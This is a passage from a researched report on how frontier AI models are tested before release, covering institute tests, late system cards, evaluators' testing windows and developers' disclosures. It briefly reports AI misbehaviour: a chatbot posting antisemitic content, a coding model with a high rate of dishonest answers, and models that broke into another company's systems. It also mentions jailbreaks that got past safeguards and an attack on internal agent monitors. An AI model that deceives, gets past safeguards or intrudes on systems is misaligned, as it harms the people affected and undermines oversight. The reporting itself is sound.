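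For biology, US AISI used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark about practical laboratory research, and compared the upgraded Sonnet's scores with those of PhD-level scientists. The model did significantly worse than the scientists on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the scientists when it had software tools for handling DNA, but worse when it didn't, so testing it only without the tools would have underestimated its abilities.

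In the o1 exercise, US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one, and o1 and most of the other models generally did worse. Some of their success on the original questions had evidently come from eliminating wrong options. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, though, such as 380 where the key had 379.

None of these questions were about biological weapons. US AISI and UK AISI said the Sonnet tests measured skill at practical research, not help with clearly dangerous work. UK AISI chose not to publish its biological findings for either model. The published results therefore provided little evidence about the danger most people had in mind.

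### What the institutes would not claim

Both technical reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had tested a few areas, using methods that were still changing, during what they called a limited period of access. NIST did not disclose its length. The institutes expected that more time would allow firmer conclusions, and they thought users would find ways to improve the models' performance that the testers had not tried. They had also spent far less on running the models than it would cost to pay a person for the same work, which may have led them to underestimate what the models could do.

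Like ARC with GPT-4, the institutes tested an early version of o1. It often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to build in ways for it to recover (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). On one set of British tasks that depends on using unreliable tools, o1 succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts, compared with 73 per cent for the older o1-preview. A later version that handled tools better might have scored higher on many tests, and the institutes made no claims about other versions. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had.

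The government testers could draw on expertise that a private evaluator would have struggled to match. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the records of o1's attempts at the cyber challenges and judged how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

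### Did the results affect the releases?

The institutes gave their findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before each launch, so the companies could have acted on them. In its accounts of the two exercises, NIST mentions no delay, retraining or new safeguard that followed. The companies may still have considered the results, but they had little reason to hold the new models back, because on most tests the models performed about as well as those already on the market.

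US AISI tested Sonnet's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked. UK AISI added some of its own and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards it tested. Anthropic released the model anyway. There is a reasonable defence of this decision, since weak safeguards matter less if the model has little dangerous ability, other companies' models had the same weakness, and developers have other ways to prevent misuse. But nobody had specified beforehand how vulnerable to jailbreaks a model had to be before a company ought to postpone its release, so the finding had no agreed consequence. The effect of such tests is easier to trace in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two institutes with finding weaknesses in the company's defences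 that it then repaired.

On launch day, customers could learn that the governments had tested these models, but not what the results were. OpenAI said in its o1 system card that the two institutes had tested a version of the model and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirmed the joint test of Sonnet and a separate assessment by METR. The institutes published their results four weeks after Sonnet's launch and thirteen days after o1's.

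### What UK AISI said it needed

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* drew on the institute's first year of work to describe what good testing requires. The institute asked for both the version of each model that the public would get and a "helpful only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to be able to switch off other safeguards and to fine-tune the model, which OpenAI had not let ARC do with GPT-4. Without this access, refusals could hide what the model is able to do.

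The institute wanted regular technical discussions with the staff who knew the model best, and the developer's own test results to check its findings against. It also wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, and it was still deciding how much of its method to reveal. If it disclosed its questions, a developer could train a model to answer them or to avoid answering them, but developers would have little reason to trust results from a method they knew nothing about.

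Time was the other difficulty. The institute was piloting three levels of testing, in which worrying results at one level would lead to the next:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard tests, with more manual work and some attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities, take another one to two weeks.
- The most thorough tests can include trials with human participants and take several weeks.

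A model that caused concern at every level could therefore need more than a month of testing before launch. Starting with the quick tests is also risky because they may miss a danger that only the slower ones would reveal. The institute acknowledged that it did not know how often this would happen.

To save time, the institute designed its tests, and even drafted the reports, before it received a model. It was also considering doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the company would release. This would give testers more time, but the findings would apply to the released model only if the two were similar enough, and the institute had no settled way to measure similarity. It thought the science was still too young for outside evaluators to certify any model as safe.

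## 2025: late and missing system cards

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump rescinded Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. The companies that had made the White House and Seoul commitments now faced a strong rival that had joined neither.

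Governments were also losing interest in safety rules. At the Paris summit in February, US Vice President JD Vance wanted "pro-growth AI policies" to come before safety, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's agreement on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. TIME cited reports from that month that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI to align with the Trump administration. A company that skipped a system card in early 2025 probably faced little risk of action from either government.

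Releases were also speeding up. In its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, allowing it to release better models more often. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep pace, with periodic checks by experts. Critics blamed competition. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first, and that safety standards were falling across the industry. The Financial Times reported that competitive pressure had led OpenAI to cut the time and resources it gave safety testers.

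No company blamed a rival for a late or missing card in the statements that journalists quoted. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get Gemini 2.5 Pro "into more people's hands asap", without explaining the hurry. Competition is a plausible cause of the lapses that followed, but this is an inference.

### Four disputed releases

| Model (2025) | Release | System card | Delay | Company's reason | Reaction |
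|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | None for the delay; said it had tested before launch | Critics saw a breach of the spirit of earlier commitments |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April; fuller version 28 April | 22 days; 34 for the fuller version | The release was "experimental" | Accusations of broken promises; a letter from British lawmakers |
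| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | No card planned | Not a frontier model | Former employee and policy analyst objected |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Dated 20 August | 42 days by the card's date | None reported | Researchers at rival companies objected |

Deep research is a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. OpenAI released it to Pro subscribers on the day it published *Introducing deep research* (2025), but did not publish the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) until more than three weeks later. In the card, OpenAI stated that it had tested the tool before launch. If so, the delay affected only when the public learned the results. The delay still mattered because OpenAI judged the tool close to giving novices meaningful help with biological threats.

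A post called *We're in Deep Research* described the release as "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. It quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped write the company's account of the GPT-2 release. Brundage said he was sad that OpenAI had provided neither a system card nor a brief discussion of red-teaming.

Google's delay lasted longer. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, called the model an "experimental version", but also the company's most intelligent model and state of the art on many benchmarks. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental.

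When the card arrived, it contained only a brief section on safety. Experts said it lacked the detail needed to assess the model's risks (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). Twelve days later, Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added results on specific dangers. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but was not yet dangerous. It called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", Fortune reported.

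OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said that it was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, replied that the improvements in GPT-4.1 made a report all the more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that publication was voluntary, but TechCrunch noted that in 2023 OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

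OpenAI's reason has some merit, since a model weaker than those already on the market probably adds little danger. But OpenAI was comparing GPT-4.1 with the best models of April 2025. The White House commitments of July 2023 named GPT-4 as an example of the frontier, and GPT-4.1 was almost certainly more powerful than GPT-4. If the frontier moves with every release, a company can skip documentation for a model that would have counted as exceptional two years earlier.

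The day after GPT-4.1 launched, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". It listed deep research as a release where it had done this, although that system card had come 23 days late. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, an internal group of OpenAI leaders makes the final decision.

xAI could not easily have described Grok 4 as a minor model. At the launch its owner, Elon Musk, called it "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The day before, the Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic ideas and called itself "MechaHitler", and the presenters did not mention this during the hour-long demonstration. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised xAI for ignoring basic safety practices, according to KnowTechie,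 which also reported that xAI claimed to have run dangerous capability evaluations without releasing the results.

It is unclear when xAI first published a model card for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists its last update as 20 August, but TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had not yet released any safety report. Either TIME missed the card or xAI published it later than its date suggests.

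### What counts as deployment

Google's defence depends on when a model counts as deployed. Doshi said that Google makes limited experimental releases to collect feedback and improve the model, and publishes a card when it launches the finished product. Releasing a model in steps can be a sensible precaution, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows, and a card for an unfinished model may soon be out of date. But days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions.

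Google published the card on 16 April for a version called "Preview", but the model itself seems to have changed little. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes this version as essentially the same as the experimental one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), last updated in June, supports this, since it lists an "Experimental" version of 25 March and a "Preview" version of 6 May but no separate version for April. If a card is due only when the label changes, a company can decide when it has to publish one by choosing when to change the label.

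Google disclosed more at each stage of release. It published no card while Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" and a short one when the model became a "preview". In the April edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report, but only once the 2.5 series became "generally available". According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, Gemini 2.0 Pro was only ever an experimental release, so under the rule Doshi described it would never have needed a card.

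The definition of deployment also affects whether outside tests count as pre-deployment testing. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after 25 March. The public was already using the model by then, so the institute tested it after release in the ordinary sense of the word. If deployment began only when Google declared the model generally available in June, the same tests could count as pre-deployment testing.

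For dangerous capabilities, public access is a better criterion than whether a model is labeled experimental. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Developers could still run trials with a small group of vetted users, because the public would not yet have access.

### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind signed by sixty British parliamentarians. Three more names appeared later. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and other members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust with governments and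 the public".

The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to set a timetable for publishing safety reports. They also asked it to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, with exact dates.

In its background document, PauseAI makes a narrower accusation than the one in the letter. It says Google violated only "the spirit" of the Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment. Google had, after all, said that it tested the model internally before release. PauseAI alleges an explicit violation only of the commitment to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Nolan and Kahn had asked Google in April whether it had submitted the model to the British or American institute, and Google had not answered. Google's later reports mentioned outside testers but did not name them.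 The charge of an explicit violation is the stronger one, although the phrase PauseAI quotes does not clearly require a company to give names or to answer by a particular date.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that these checks covered Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google left out of this statement when the checks took place, but it gave TIME that information and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers. It admitted no fault, but five months after the release it had answered the question it avoided in April.

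The letter is not good evidence that Google behaved worse than its competitors. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. He said that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The revised *Preparedness Framework* also covers what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if:

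- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 of 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block only 50. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to block only 60 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly rise, announced the change, and showed that its safeguards were still stronger than the rival's.

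The argument for this is that strict safeguards prevent little harm if a malicious user can switch to another product, and they may hinder legitimate work. However, a second poorly protected model gives that user another chance to succeed. If several companies adopted the same rule, one careless release could let all of them relax their standards, each staying only slightly above the weakest. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but it would decide for itself whether it had met the first condition. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

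OpenAI wrote more loosely in its announcement that it "may adjust our requirements", the phrase that drew attention in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The permission in the framework itself covers only the level of safeguards. It does not allow OpenAI to skip a test or a system card because a competitor has done so, and it could not have justified the missing card for GPT-4.1.

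OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it makes ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a special announcement of this comparison, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments.

### Excuses and silence

Google treated an experimental release as exempt from the duty to publish a system card, and OpenAI did the same for a model it did not consider frontier. Both also published cards late, OpenAI for deep research and Google for Gemini. None of the companies is on record as saying that the public had no right to expect a card. By Kratochwil and Ruggie's test, these responses suggest that the companies recognised that they were expected to publish one.

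xAI's initial silence is harder to interpret, but researchers at two competing companies objected to it. In July Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described a system card as "an industry-standard safety report".

xAI soon began to make excuses of its own. In August it published a framework that set a limit of 50 per cent on a model's rate of dishonest answers in a particular test. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, the following week and reported a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI argued in the system card that the result was not a serious concern, because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. It had published an unfavourable result but released the model anyway, with an exception that it had not announced in advance.

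Those who think the norm was hollow can point out that the companies kept their models on the market while the public waited for system cards, and that no government penalised them. Some cards also contained little information when they came. Critics found Meta's card for Llama 4, released that April, short and lacking in detail. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued that without a card, nobody could know whether Google had run any safety evaluations. A late card partly answers this objection by reporting results, but outsiders still cannot question those results before the model is in use.

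Three of the four releases eventually had a card, and critics could name the promises each company appeared to have broken. Both facts are evidence that the norm held. The lapses were also not uniform. TIME noted that OpenAI had published a safety report for GPT-5, its main release that August, on launch day.

These cases suggest that leading companies were expected to publish a card for a major model at some point, and felt obliged to explain when they did not. They were much less bound to publish by launch day or to let outsiders decide which models were major. Whether they always tested before release is a separate question, and the main evidence for 2025 is the companies' own statements.

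xAI has not settled into a consistent practice since. It published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April 2026, but in July, under its new name SpaceXAI, it released Grok 4.5 without a card, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*.

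## How widely, how long and how openly models are tested

Disputes over individual releases draw attention to the companies that fell short, but they can't show how common testing was. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked many companies the same questions. Their results mostly measure what companies disclosed, since outsiders can't count undisclosed tests.

### What companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

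Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that had joined the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence that it had met them. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

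The average was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6. These averages cover much besides testing, such as watermarks and education programmes. Four of the indicators come closest to pre-deployment testing, and the number of companies that earned each one was as follows:

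| Indicator | July 2023 group (7) | September 2023 group (8) | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| External red-teaming | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Red-teaming of all the listed risks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Published safety evaluations | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Only five of the sixteen earned credit for publishing safety evaluations, and all five were early signatories. Signing early probably explains little in itself, since Inflection also signed in July 2023 but scored 37 per cent, below the September group's average. The other six early signatories, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74 per cent. These six include the companies with the most capable models, which have the most to test and report.

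A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Three companies earned credit for external red-teaming but not for internal red-teaming, probably because of what they chose to write about. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some signatories hardly build models of their own. The paper's text and tables also give different scores for a few companies, such as Palantir (37 or 47 per cent).

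METR's comparison of December 2025 covered the frontier safety policies of twelve companies. Nine of the companies were American, and the others were Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None was from China or the European Union, although Zhipu.ai and Mistral had promised a policy at Seoul. Nine of the twelve policies set out when or how often the company will evaluate its models.

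Companies promise less in their policies about external evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of these policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI provides for it "when available and feasible". The Seoul commitments had already used "as appropriate" in 2024, so the leading companies' own rules are no stricter on this point than the text they signed.

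### What the published reports leave out

Readers can't always judge the test results a company publishes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) assessed the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. In most cases two analysts checked each test separately, all three authors then resolved their disagreements, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object.

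Together, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, and eight in full. Individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's account of a test on laboratory protocols met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, at least in part. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. None of the reports contained a sample question with its answer, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what evidence would have overturned the company's conclusion.

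Some of the missing details change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, which suggests no progress, but it used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it only after OpenAI's report. Even so, readers had no warning that the easier version might hide a difference.

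Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers couldn't see how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version.

The study describes something close to the best practice of its time, because Reed and colleagues deliberately chose detailed reports. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little on these dangers to compare. Even a well-documented test can be a poor one. McCaslin was also the lead author of the standard, which appeared after the three reports.

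General measures of openness are less useful here. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies on 100 indicators, most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities, and found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. The fall is hard to interpret because, according to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team had changed the indicators, made several of them stricter and added companies it had never scored before, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. The index also found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations, but with little third-party involvement and little detail on method.

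IBM came first in that index with 95 points. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of red-teaming at IBM, so a company can be very open about its models without showing that it tests them for severe dangers. At the other end, xAI scored 14 and shared nothing about its model's risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. That score is for Grok 3, the model listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and xAI has published system cards for some later models.

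### Who tests from outside, and on what terms

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared external testing at eight developers. It found some at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, but none for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Much of the detail came from companies' own answers to a survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered it, a first for the index.

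OpenAI listed nine outside groups that had tested GPT-5, among them METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes. One of the nine was a team from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The institute recorded UK AISI and Apollo Research as outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google described its evaluators' fields of expertise and said it paid them, but did not name them individually, a practice that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also noted. xAI told the institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, but did not say who they were. Z.ai named a Chinese state research academy that had evaluated "general safety issues".

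The terms also differed in who controlled the findings. OpenAI had the final say over what its system card reported about outside tests, although METR published its own full report. Google's staff wrote the reports themselves and rated the severity of the outputs that evaluators collected. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a review in which the company could remove material. Z.ai said its evaluators could publish without approval once the model was out.

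OpenAI acknowledged that external testing of GPT-5 finished only after broad internal deployment, while xAI and Z.ai said theirs finished before that stage. By the companies' own accounts, xAI gave its external evaluator more time and earlier access than OpenAI did. But xAI's evaluator is unnamed and so cannot confirm or dispute the company's account, which makes OpenAI's less flattering answers better evidence than xAI's.

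Evaluators also need enough access to find what they are looking for. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read what comes back. A developer may also remove its refusals or switch off its filters for them.
- With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings or train it further on data of their own.
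- With white-box access, they can inspect and alter its internal state in full.

Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability than testers with deeper access. The main argument against granting deeper access is that it makes it easier for an evaluator to leak or reconstruct a company's secrets. Most outside testing in September 2026 still used an interface for sending prompts, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues.

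### How long evaluators get

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. This is a useful yardstick even for earlier models, although their developers could not have known of it. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, so a window of seven calendar days is 25 per cent of that minimum.

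miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed, up to April 2026. An AI model drafted the compilation and miclchen checked only parts of it, so its figures need care.

| Model and launch | Evaluator | Window | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 21% |
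| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week | 25% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 25% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | 54% or 75% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | under a week | under 25% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 50% |
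| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | a week | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | a week | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 29% |

Other sources support two of these rows. The Future of Life Institute reports that the longest window for GPT-5 was between two and three weeks, and that UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September, a week before the launch. Charnock and colleagues report the window for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as less than a week in one passage of their paper on access and as one week in another. The remaining rows rely on passages that miclchen quotes from system cards and evaluators' reports.

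No testing window in the table is as long as the European figure. GPT-5's may have come close, because METR received its first version exactly four weeks before launch, but it is unclear whether METR kept its access until launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outsiders rarely got a model more than a few weeks before launch.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually lack the time to design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. A longer window may delay the launch. Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before release, so evaluators who start four weeks early may test a version rather different from the one the public gets.

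UK AISI had Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days, the shortest testing window. In 2024 the institute had estimated that even its quickest tests would take one to two weeks, so three days would have been too short to run them unless it had become much faster since.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive or scheme, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch on 5 February. It has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. According to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it decided to give no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this openly and launched the model on schedule.

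A count of outside evaluators would have included Apollo, although it gave the public no verdict. By declining, Apollo avoided endorsing a test it considered inadequate, but it had no power to obtain more time. Anthropic knew about the problem, since four months earlier it had described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

### Did testing shrink from months to days?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The table is consistent with the "days" figure, since METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, but the "months" and "days" figures may describe different things.

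The months probably refer to GPT-4. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before that launch, but this included its own tests and retraining, and it never said how long any one outside expert could use the model. For GPT-4o, outsiders had access to various versions from early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch in May, but OpenAI again gave only the length of the whole exercise. Seven days, by contrast, is the time one organisation had with one version of one model, and a company can give every evaluator only a week even when its whole testing programme lasts three months.

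METR's testing periods at OpenAI come closest to a like-for-like series. They went from 6 and 12 days in September 2024 to 7 days in February 2025, at least 15 days that April and three weeks in August, then back to two weeks in November. METR's time therefore grew over the period in which testing supposedly collapsed. The series has no starting point in 2023, however, because nobody has published how long METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, had with GPT-4. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's own staff, so the newspaper could be right that they had much less time than before.

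Anthropic's disclosed testing windows do not show the same growth. METR had about a week in February 2025. UK AISI had less than a week that September, eight days in November and three working days in February 2026. The evaluators and their tasks differ, so this is weak evidence of a decline, but it shows no move towards 20 business days.

The number of days is a crude measure of testing effort. A team of ten can do more in a week than one person in a month, and an evaluator with deep access can use the time better. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Both visits gave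 outsiders a view of internal systems that normal testing doesn't offer, but they aren't in the table because neither tested a new model before release.

The table is also a biased sample, because it includes only windows whose length somebody disclosed. If companies disclose long windows more readily than short ones, the typical window is shorter than the typical one in the table. The table omits developers that give outsiders no access, whose window is effectively zero. Anthropic looks worse than companies that disclose nothing, because its system cards give the dates.

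Google told the Future of Life Institute that its longest continuous window for an outside evaluator before deployment was between three and five weeks, longer than METR had with GPT-5. The model version tested in that window is undisclosed. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that the institute lists for external testing is the preview of 6 May 2025, six weeks after Google had opened the model to the public. If that window was for the preview, the testing was pre-deployment only under Google's own definition of deployment.

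### Coverage by developer in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine developers and evidence up to 3 June. The table combines its findings on dangerous capability evaluations with findings about outsiders from both the index and the November 2025 comparison.

| Developer | Model assessed in 2026 | Published dangerous capability results | Outside testing |
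|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, misalignment | Yes, named evaluators |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | The same four areas | Yes, named evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same four areas | Yes, mostly unnamed |
| Meta | Muse Spark | The same four areas | None found for Llama 4; some by 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Biology and chemistry, cyber, deception | Yes by its own account, unnamed |
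| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | None found | Little or nothing to assess |
| DeepSeek | V4 | None found | None found in 2025 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | No details of any evaluation for danger | A state academy, by its own account |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | None found | None found in 2025 |

A panel of seven experts graded the companies' risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four an F. The panel complained that almost none of the leading companies obtains a truly independent review of its evaluations, and that none had run an uplift trial on the model in question. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its grades matter less than the evidence it lists beside them.

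Meta's reporting changed the most. Critics had found its model card for Llama 4 thin, but for Muse Spark, released in April 2026, it published a long report on the evidence behind its decision to launch. Meta concluded that without safeguards the model reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats, and that safeguards lowered the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on eight such documents, Samadi (2026) called the report the most expansive and praised it for separating what the model can do from the risk of the finished product. Samadi also warned that so much detail can inspire confidence before readers understand the limits of the tests.

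xAI compared Grok 4.1 with other models on knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, but assigned it no level of risk and published nothing on its ability to do AI research. The card also reported more deception and manipulation than before. The index did not cover xAI's later models, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5.

Mistral, the only developer in the index from the European Union, had the lowest overall score. The institute found neither the frontier safety policy that Mistral had promised at Seoul nor any results from dangerous capability tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had made no such promise, also had not published any such results for their latest models.

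Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding security holes in real software. It presented the score as a measure of the model's skill, not as part of a risk assessment. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess how dangerous Claude Opus 4.7 might be.

The institute cautions against a simple comparison between Chinese and American companies. Chinese developers respond more to state rules and official standards than to voluntary promises, and the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers these dangers. They may also run tests that they don't publish. The lack of published results still matters because some of these developers are not far behind American companies, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Outsiders could test R1 without permission, but only after its public release.

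## Laws that require testing or reports on it, 2025 and 2026

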